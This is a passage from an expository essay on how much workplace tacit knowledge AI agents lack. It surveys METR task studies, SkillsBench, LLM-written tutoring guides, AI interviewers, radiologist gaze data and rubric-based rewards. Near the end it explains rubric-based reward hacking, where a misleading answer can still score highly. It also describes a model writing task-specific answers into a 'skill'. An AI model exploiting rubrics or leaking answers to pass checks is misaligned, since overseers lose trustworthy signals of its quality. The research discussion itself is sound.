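| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program for keeping track of data.) Anyone could look up most of what they lacked. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context particular to the project. In about 30 attempts, no model fully succeeded at adding the comments, which was among the easiest tasks for a maintainer.

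Maintainers also agreed with one another about the quality of a solution much more closely than did contractors who scored the same kind of work. The maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for the contractors. The maintainers seem to have shared standards that the contractors didn't know, although they may just have been better judges of code.

Missing context may add a roughly fixed delay to each job, even though the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer on the four issues, as we would expect if a newcomer needed an hour or so to get oriented and then worked at nearly normal speed. Such a delay would matter a great deal for a five-minute repair and very little for a week's work. Four issues are too few to establish this, though, and a larger job may involve more parts of the project that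 a newcomer has to learn.

### What a time horizon measures

The distinction matters for METR's best-known measure of progress. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

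The skilled person in this definition is a newcomer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained to be fair to both people and models, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. In the study of METR's own issues, the models' success also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

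Suppose a job in a real project would take a newcomer 27 hours. If insiders are five to 18 times as fast, one of them could do it in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. If instead a newcomer only loses about an hour at the start, an insider would need about 26 hours. The same horizon could therefore represent as little as an hour and a half of an experienced employee's work or more than three days of it. We can't tell from METR's published comparison which is closer for long tasks.

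The November update also included a less tidy task. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A useful evaluation has to fill a gap that the staff care about, which a newcomer might not recognise. But it also has to be a good idea, so we can't attribute the failure to missing context alone.

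### Developers who already knew the code

METR had also studied how AI tools affect people who already have the context. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

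The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Before starting, they forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent. It increased their time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20 percent.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, one of which was implicit knowledge of the project. One developer said that the AI acted like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong places. Another said that the maintainers knew what data the code would have to handle and why a particular line had to stay to support older versions. This information, the developer said, was very hard to give the model. The developer could explain the line to an interviewer, but it was difficult to anticipate which of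 the many such facts the model would need for the next task.

These comments make missing context a plausible cause of the slowdown, but the trial varied access to AI, not the amount of context, so it can't show how much of the 19 percent was due to missing context. The other four explanations included unreliable AI output and developers' excessive optimism about AI. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would have to give the same developers the same tools on unfamiliar projects, or give the model a thorough written account of the familiar ones.

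The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method designed for small samples and gets a 95 percent interval from a 0.2 percent reduction in time to a 41.6 percent increase. METR's own interval ran from a 1.6 percent increase to a 39 percent increase.

The result soon went out of date. METR repeated the trial in late 2025, and nine returning developers took 18 or 25 percent less time with AI, depending on the calculation method. METR warned that some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. The developers presumably still knew things about their projects that were not in writing. The newer tools may have become better at inferring those things from the code, or they may have saved more time elsewhere than they lost by getting those things wrong.

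By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic, according to a securities filing the company made in October. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Agents can therefore draw on what the engineers know through both the instructions at the start and the corrections at the end. The 90 percent figure shows that agents can write nearly all of a company's code with such help, but not how much the engineers had to add or how the agents would do without them.

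### Code that works and code that maintainers accept

If an agent lacks a project's unwritten standards, its code may work and still be unacceptable. METR examined this in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), using 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the project developers' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The common problems were inadequate tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting. Projects often write down rules about formatting and documentation, so some of these failures came from ignoring available context. The study was small, and the model was well over a year behind the best ones of late 2026.

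*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examines real contributions that agents submitted to software projects. Projects accepted routine work, such as changes to build scripts, more often than new functions or work on connecting language models to other software. The paper suggests that the less successful tasks may require a deeper understanding of the system and the project's particular requirements. Those tasks may also be harder for other reasons, and acceptance rates can't separate the two explanations.

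Missing context can also make a test unfair. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from this collection of real software faults. The auditors picked problems that models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. In another 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. For one problem, the tests looked for a function that the original programmer had created, but the description didn't give its name.

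An agent could repair that fault perfectly and still fail the test because it chose a different name. As in the one-choice example, skill can't make up for the missing information. An agent that passed might have guessed the name or seen the original repair during training. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about ability, and a high score may be too.

### Giving agents an expert's written procedures

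Researchers can also measure the value of context by adding it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can open while it works. A skill might contain a procedure, a template and a short program. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software. People wrote the skills for a class of problems and were not allowed to include the answer to a particular task. Eighteen combinations of a model and its supporting software each attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without them.

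The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 reached the highest rate, 67.3 percent. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, solved 34.9 percent of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them.

Some of the largest gains came from a single piece of professional knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and succeeded 1.9 percent of the time. Their success rate rose to 68.5 percent with a skill that explained how to apply the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the method the United States Geological Survey uses.

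That method is public and was very probably in the models' training data. The agents lacked the knowledge that a professional would use it here. Much of what the skills supplied was knowledge of this kind, so SkillsBench is better evidence about existing context that nobody has pointed out to the agent than about a workplace's private customs. Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and among the smallest in software, at 11.6. Li, Liu and colleagues think models gain less where their training already covered the procedures well.

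The average gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample of work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of well above average quality. The extra text may also have helped for reasons unrelated to expertise, since no group received an equally long but uninformative document.

The success rate rose by 21.5 points on tasks with skills of moderate length, but by only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest skills. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them. In several of these, the expert's procedure was correct but so elaborate that the agent got stuck in it, when a simpler approach would have worked. Experts who write down a method may not think to explain when it isn't needed.

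### When a model writes its own procedures

If models have already learned most of these methods, they might be able to write the skills themselves. SkillsBench tested this with three of the 18 combinations. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote skills without solving it. It then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills from experts |
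|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. An earlier version of the benchmark found a much smaller average loss, 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026), but it used different agents and somewhat different tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the tasks have changed enough to make scores hard to compare across versions.

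When the researchers read a sample of the runs, they found more ordinary problems than the difficulty people often have in putting their knowledge into words. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In a run with Claude Code, the agent spent so long writing the skills that it had no time left for the task. These failures are not evidence of what the model did or didn't know.

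Some of the skills were also wrong. One task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model's skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres and included a conversion, so both attempts that used it were out by a factor of 1,000. The expert's skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the instructions must have been ambiguous, and the agent had no sure way of finding out the fact that the expert had supplied.

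The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact faulty parts of a web application, which the model had found by inspecting it in the first session. No attempt succeeded with the expert's skill, which gave only general advice. The researchers call the model's skill a leak because it recorded the answers to one task instead of a reusable procedure. But for someone who only wants that application repaired, such a list might be more useful than a general procedure.

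Even good procedures help only if the agent finds them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks in increasingly difficult stages. It first required agents to load the experts' skills, then let them choose whether to, then mixed in irrelevant skills, and finally made them search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even across the stages where the right skills were still provided. Even if a company has written everything down, its agents may therefore still work without the relevant page.

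### Asking a question

An agent could avoid many of these errors by asking, but only if it realises that it is unsure. In the one-choice example, asking the expert first would close the gap of 0.2 points, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.2 points.

Early agents were bad at seeking out the context they needed. In METR's 2025 tests, the instructions told agents where to find a document explaining how to use a programming interface, but they typically guessed the commands first and read the document only after an error. GDPval didn't allow questions, though OpenAI said when it announced the benchmark that later versions would be more interactive.

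In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can ask questions. They shortened descriptions of software faults to remove important details. Some agents had only the short description, while others could also question a simulated user, a second model that had the full description. The agents that could ask did considerably better. However, most of the models had difficulty telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked unless their instructions encouraged it. This fits the argument that a model trained on text learns to ask only as often as the people who wrote the text did.

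The simulated user had the answers in writing and could always supply them. A real colleague may have forgotten why a line of code is there, or may never have known and offer a plausible reason anyway, like the shoppers with the identical stockings. Questions work well for context that someone can state once prompted, such as the millimetres in the 3D scan, but they can't recover a cue that the colleague uses without noticing.

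### Recording people at work

To learn cues like that, an imitator needs records of what people do. In METR's trial with experienced developers, researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29 percent of the time the developers worked, in steps of roughly ten seconds. The recordings showed how long developers spent on different activities with and without AI. This was much more reliable than asking the developers, whose own estimates got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

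METR also watched 50 recordings of contractors. On the shortest tasks, the contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit their work. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background. An imitator could use such recordings to learn where a newcomer looks things up.

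A maintainer who makes the same repair in five minutes looks up very little. The recording shows the maintainer opening the right file at once and making a short change, but not why they chose that file or left the odd line below it alone. Keystrokes add the corrections and pauses but, like the flight simulator's log, not the reasons. People who already know the context therefore leave less evidence of it in a recording, so a company that wants to capture how its staff find things out might do better to record new employees, or experienced ones on an unfamiliar project.

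Conversations with agents may be more revealing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. METR used the transcripts to estimate how much time the agents saved, but they also contain people's instructions and their corrections when an agent gets something wrong. A developer who types "leave that line, older versions need it" records a fact that nobody had written down. The developer does so only because an agent made or risked the mistake, so facts that have not yet come up in a task remain unwritten.

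Documents are easier to collect than video, but the tasks in GDPval leave out some of the context of the original work. Professionals built the tasks from real work, but the researchers excluded tasks that needed personal information or private software, and removed details that could identify the professionals before publishing any tasks. Much of a workplace's context is information of this kind, such as which client complains about late invoices.

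Workers have reasons to object to recording. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found that monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was open and less invasive. These studies concerned monitoring to manage people, and workers may feel more strongly about recordings meant to train a system that could do their job. Vlaanderen thought that some experts in the 1980s withheld knowledge for that reason. Workers who know their screens are being recorded can also phone someone instead of writing a message, and the record will then lack whatever they settle.

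## Mathematics tutors: a language model infers the rules from what experts did

A company that has recorded its experts at work still has to turn the records into advice a newcomer can follow. Rule induction did something similar for soybean diseases, but only after people had reduced each plant to a list of descriptors. A language model can read a conversation directly and write advice in ordinary sentences. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared such advice for mathematics tutoring with a guide that other researchers had drawn from interviews with teachers.

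### The guide from the interviews

The interview guide comes from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses transcripts from an online service that tutored American children in first to fifth grade. The tutors were novices who often responded to mistakes with stock phrases. When one child said 15 − 6 was 11, the tutor replied, "That was a good effort."

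Two experienced teachers rewrote replies like this one to make them more useful and caring. Every week they discussed their changes with a researcher, who asked what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This was a form of cognitive task analysis, and it led to three steps, which two more teachers then checked:

1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess, a misread question or a careless slip.
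2. Choose a strategy. The guide lists ten, including giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student.

Teachers recorded these decisions for 700 conversations and wrote their own replies. For the child who answered 11, a teacher suggested counting down six numbers from 15 and listed them down to 9.

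Wang and colleagues then asked other teachers to compare new replies with the tutors' originals on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts' replies averaged 1.02 and GPT-4's averaged 0.51. GPT-4's average rose to 0.83 when it received an expert's decisions about the conversation, and fell to 0.26 when it received random ones. It did just as well, at 0.84, when it chose from the lists itself. GPT-4 therefore needed only the lists to match its score with an expert's decisions, but a novice can't learn from them which strategy suits which error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide condenses what the experts know and may leave its users with incomplete information.

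### Three guides from GPT-4o

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 320 of these conversations. Each included the novice's reply and an expert's. They asked for the expert's thinking as a series of steps, and a typical result had eight:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Begin by acknowledging the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
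6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the student has understood.
8. End with praise.

GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but with only three steps, to match the interview guide.

In Study 1, GPT-4o replied to students' mistakes in 122 new conversations, with one of the guides or none. In Study 2, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics were randomly assigned to a guide or to no guide. Each person saw three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

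GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in Study 1 also for sounding human. For the novices, Cho and colleagues reported

gap = expert's score − novice's score

for the same conversation, so a smaller gap is better.

| Guide | Study 1: GPT-4o's gain over no guide | Study 2: novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews, three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
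| From GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o with conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o with conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted conversation guide beat the interview guide by 0.246 points in Study 1 and cut the novices' gap by a further 0.517 points in Study 2. When restricted to three steps, it had no statistically significant advantage in Study 1 and no advantage at all in Study 2.

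Study 2 is the better test of whether the guides help people, and Cho and colleagues registered their plans for it in advance. But it used only one version of each guide, which the researchers picked from ten. They also excluded between 6 and 15 of the 100 people in each group that had a guide, but only one from the group without. The attention check asked which steps the guide contained, so people without a guide could not fail it. These uneven exclusions may exaggerate the benefit of having a guide, but should matter less when comparing one guide with another.

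### Most of the gain was in caring

The scores for the separate qualities show where the advantage over the interview guide came from. In Study 1 it was

(0.170 for usefulness + 0.448 for caring + 0.119 for sounding human) ÷ 3 = 0.246

and the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, the conversation guide was ahead by 0.818 points on caring, with no reliable difference on usefulness.

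Cho and colleagues attribute this to the guides' wording. The conversation guide tells tutors to *begin* by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 percent of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations also recommends a supportive tone, but less concretely and only in its seventh and eighth steps, and about 40 percent of replies in that group opened this way. In the interview guide, encouragement is just one option in each of two long lists.

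A teacher could easily have told an interviewer that tutors should praise the child's effort, so GPT-4o's inferring that rule is weak evidence that it recovered something experts can't put into words. Praise also didn't clearly separate the experts from the novices in the transcripts, since "Good try" was one of the tutoring service's stock phrases. In one conversation, a child is told that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and answers that Mike has ten left. The novice tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also says "Great try!", but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats. Suggesting the drawing took a teacher's expertise, and the conversation guide covers it only with a general instruction to provide an example or analogy.

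### Testing the claim in the title

Cho and colleagues also tried replacing their conversation guide with two sets of general tips, published by American universities and colleges, on correcting students in any subject. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with either set as with the guide. The guide was ahead on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, while the tips did as well or better on caring. The lead on usefulness is the best evidence that the guide contains something specific to teaching mathematics. But the overall result fits the title poorly, because people wrote the tips.

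Another comparison suggests that the interview guide set a low standard. It scored 0.246 points below the conversation guide, while tips for tutoring students who write essays in English as a second language scored 0.263 below. If advice about essays works about as well as the interview guide, either that guide is a poor summary of what the teachers knew or the scores do not reflect well what matters in teaching mathematics.

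Cho and colleagues call the interview guide the "human best effort", but it came from one project in which two teachers helped develop a set of categories. Another interview method might have recovered more. The format may also have put the teachers at a disadvantage, since GPT-4o lost its advantage when it had to use three steps. It would be fairer to ask the teachers for eight concrete instructions to a beginner, or to have GPT-4o write eight steps from the interview transcripts.

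The experts' replies did surprisingly badly. GPT-4o scored the replies it wrote without a guide only about 0.04 points below the experts' replies, and those it wrote with the conversation guide 0.675 points above them. In Wang and colleagues' study, teachers had clearly preferred the experts' replies to those of the older GPT-4. One possible reason for the difference is that Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that let students correct themselves. The teacher who counted down to 9 gave the answer away, so that reply would probably lose points, even if it was the right help for that child.

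A guide that raises scores above the experts' may not accurately describe what the experts do. GPT-4o may have left out the teachers' lapses, as the cloned autopilots left out the pilots', or it may have added ideas about good teaching that didn't come from the experts' examples. Researchers could check the guide's accuracy by testing whether it predicts which strategy an expert will choose in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues' data already include the experts' choices.

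Cho and colleagues answer some of these doubts with further tests:

- **The scoring.** Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Disagreement among the tutors can't explain the lower figure, because their averaged ratings were about as reliable for usefulness as for caring. The 40 replies also came from seven sources, so there were too few from each to show which guide the tutors would have preferred.
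- **Other models.** The pattern was similar when xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each repeated the whole of Study 1, and the conversation guide again beat the interview guide. However, the three guides that each Claude model wrote did not differ significantly from one another, so seeing the experts' replies gave no clear benefit. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide won.
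- **Copying the experts' style.** Guides based on one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results, which improved with more conversations and then levelled off. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o learned how experts decide. But a model that was only picking up the experts' tone would also need more than a few replies to do it.

The task suited the method because the experts wrote their replies from the same transcripts that GPT-4o read, with no extra context. A tutor in a live session can also see a shared whiteboard, which the transcripts omit. Cho and colleagues had to leave out 158 of the 280 conversations available for testing because the mathematics problem wasn't clear from the text.

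No students saw the replies in either project, so we don't know whether any of the guides helps children learn. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title, that GPT-4o turned examples into instructions that beginners could follow more easily than one set of interview categories, mainly because the instructions included being kind.

### Interviews that a language model conducts

A language model can also question people directly, which would reduce the cost of skilled interviewers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) measured how much such an interview reveals about a person's decisions. A model asked 46 adults ten questions about areas of their lives, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. They then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 read each transcript and tried to predict that person's choices.

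| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The hour of interviewing made no reliable difference, and the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Among 26 of the participants, follow-up questions that the model tailored to each person worked no better than four fixed ones.

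To check whether GPT-5 had overlooked useful evidence in the transcripts, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine its 453 wrong answers to the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85 percent of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. A second model largely agreed. The interviews did contain other information, since adding the tailored questions raised GPT-5's success at identifying people's self-reported personality type from 33 to 54 percent, with two guesses allowed.

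These people weren't experts, and the dilemmas had no correct answers. The interviewer also asked general questions about them, not about times they had faced a similar choice. The critical decision method avoids this by starting with a real incident. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decisions of interest, although their fixed questions, which went partway towards this, did not help.

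Language models can at least keep people talking. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model in *Can AI interview?*. The model asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 percent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they couldn't rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, so the study doesn't show how a model would compare with someone experienced in the critical decision method.

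Workplace trials have had mixed results. *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, by Roudiere and Lento, describes a system that interviewed 12 employees of a consulting firm about their projects and drafted their reports. This took 94 minutes on average, compared with the four to five hours employees usually needed. A language model rated the reports slightly above the firm's best hand-written ones, but the drafts occasionally included invented details. Employees were least satisfied with the section on the work they had done, and seven of the 12 locked it to make the system move on. *Delegating Process Knowledge Acquisition To Domain Experts Through Large Language Models*, by Schinckus, Klievtsova and colleagues (2026), reports on 39 sessions with 25 people in three Belgian organisations and identifies 15 challenges, including keeping the level of detail consistent.

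### Showing a model where radiologists look

An eye-tracker may show where a cue is even when the expert uses it without noticing. As a radiologist reads a chest X-ray, the eye-tracker records each *fixation*, a point where the eyes pause. The radiologist therefore leaves something like Carlson's circles just by looking.

In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju (2025) trained a system to classify chest X-rays, both with and without data on radiologists' eye fixations. Adding the fixations raised the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with a condition higher than one without it, by 4.4 percent. The F1 score, which is high only if the system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, rose by 13.3 percent. The system's focus still matched the radiologists' only modestly, with a correlation of 0.306. Besides the X-ray, the system also received marked regions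 of the image and transcribed text.

The gain suggests that fixations contain useful information, but not that this information is a radiologist's expertise, since any hint that directs a system towards the lungs might help. Training another copy on medical students' fixations would show how much the radiologists' experience adds.

Newer systems use more of the recording. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes a model that learned from where radiologists looked in an image and in what order, using more than 30,000 key frames. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses gaze only in an early stage of training, so a hospital would not need an eye-tracker to use the finished model. It also reports that some collections pair the eye movements with what the radiologist was saying at the time, which could help connect a place in the image with a reason.

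A fixation shows that a radiologist looked at a shadow, but not what they noticed about it. They may have paused because the shadow was a sign of disease, or because it puzzled them and turned out to be harmless. A model that copies experts' gaze can also overlook what they overlook, such as the forehead, which the forensic specialists neglected.

Yuan (2026) proposes two untested frameworks that would record or model more than behaviour. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan suggests collecting, over long periods, experts' early impressions that something is going wrong, and having the experts check how a system interprets them. In *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, Yuan argues that two experts may take the same action for different reasons, and proposes modelling the competing professional commitments behind their choices.

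## Stories, proofs and peer review: how much of a judgement fits into written criteria

When GPT-4o scored tutors' replies for usefulness and caring, it used a short *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Developers also use rubrics to train models. Outcome-based reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, but no program can check whether a medical explanation is clear or a story is gripping. So developers list what a good answer should contain, and a second model, the grader, scores each attempt against the list. Some developers use the same set of general written principles, often called a constitution, for every question.

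Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weights of good points present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming the right drug, 1 for mentioning side effects and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that names the right drug and avoids jargon but omits the side effects scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the answer is also unusually kind, or misleading in a way the rubric doesn't cover, it still scores 0.8. Training on these scores therefore doesn't account for anything the rubric's writers couldn't put into words or didn't think to include.

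### Three models of the same choices

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement is left out of written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them, and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used choices people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which articles editors put on the homepage and which jokes readers upvoted, rather than asking anyone for ratings or reasons.

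They compared three models of these choices:

- **Programmed checks only.** A program might run a software project's tests or measure how a story's paragraphs vary.
- **Checks and written criteria.** A language model also scores each text on criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. A further model learns how to combine the scores.
- **A model trained directly on the choices.** A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the texts and learns to predict which ones people chose, without having to give a reason.

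The *articulability gap* is how much better the directly trained model predicts people's choices than the model limited to written criteria and programmed checks. Spangher and colleagues measure how well each model predicts using AUC, which here is the chance that the model scores a favoured text above one that wasn't favoured. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. Programmed checks predicted which stories would be popular with an AUC of 0.609. Adding written criteria raised this to 0.665, and the directly trained model reached 0.792. So

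articulability gap = 0.792 − 0.665 = 0.127

articulable share = (0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

The checks and criteria captured 57 percent of what the directly trained model could predict beyond chance. The directly trained model also misses some of what readers like in a story, so the figure is not a share of everything they like.

### Where the criteria did well

Written criteria could account for at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and some tasks within them differ considerably.

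| Judgement to predict | Checks and criteria | Trained on choices | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article on the homepage | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Upvotes for a joke | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for a mathematics answer | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Code merged into a project | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Engagement with a news tweet | 0.600 | 0.646 | 68% |
| Paper accepted by a conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
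| Citations of a paper | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvotes for a story | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate, so the result for jokes surprised them. But one of the two strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the language model whether people will like the joke. Like "look of the baby" in the nurses' interviews, it names a quality without describing it. The other criterion, a misdirection followed by a reveal, is closer to an explanation.

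The lowest articulable share, 27 percent, came from moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit forums, including one for horror stories and one about books. With the forums pooled, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 and the directly trained model 0.889. When Spangher and colleagues fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from forums giving different weights to criteria that someone could state. An analyst who pools communities can mistake their disagreements for something nobody can put into words. However, separate models did not help in eight other tasks, including paper acceptance and story upvotes.

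The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. However, they acknowledge in an appendix that the number of judges largely depends on the kind of judgement, since one person accepts an answer, a few reviewers assess a paper and a crowd votes. Two question-and-answer sites allow a closer comparison. On the mathematics site, the gap was 8 to 10 percent of predictable preference when one person chose the best answer and 26 percent when readers voted. On the programming site, it was 8 to 12 percent for one person and 8 percent for voters, so the number of judges alone doesn't explain the size of the gap.

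### Choosing one text from several

A reward model, which scores a model's attempts during training, has to pick out the better of several answers. Spangher and colleagues therefore tested how often each model's top choice was one that people had chosen. The directly trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Its success rate was 17 percentage points higher for highly cited papers, 11 for accepted papers and 6 for popular stories. When the two models picked different papers, the directly trained model picked the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model did.

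Even when the gap is small, written criteria can lead to poor choices. On the mathematics site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the loss from relying on the criteria was about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only 1 for votes. If several answers are almost equally good, a small scoring error can change which one ranks first.

The researchers also had the models rank stories written by language models and some written by people. On average, the criteria model ranked the directly trained model's favourites higher than the directly trained model ranked the criteria model's favourites. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that had full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The directly trained model chose a first-person account with no dialogue, which had the opposite scores.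 Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that training on written criteria would lead models away from preferences that people haven't stated. The ranking test is weak evidence for this, because the researchers didn't ask readers which stories were better or train a story-writing model on either set of scores.

### What else could explain the gap

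The gap might exist because the researchers missed some useful criteria. They used four different methods to search for them, and as the number for the story task rose from 8 to 144, the AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.665 and seemed to be levelling off at 0.668. They also adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find:

most that further criteria could add = gain from the last round × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

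*m* is the share of criteria in the last round that had not appeared in any earlier round. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.01 and half its criteria were new, further searching should add at most another 0.01. This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, but it might find a rare, important cue late.

By this estimate, further criteria could add more than 0.05 in five tasks, including two of the three peer-review tasks (citations and the choice of papers for spotlight talks). The third, paper acceptance, has no such estimate because the search for its criteria was exploratory. So the large gap in peer review, one of the study's main results, is less certain than the gap for stories.

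Better judging didn't close the gaps either. The researchers tried language models from several companies as judges and rewrote the instructions for each one. The largest gain in AUC was 0.05, for paper acceptance, which still left it 0.08 below the directly trained model. Combining the scores in other ways made no difference. That rules out the problem in the soybean project, where the pathologists had named useful cues but the rules combined them badly.

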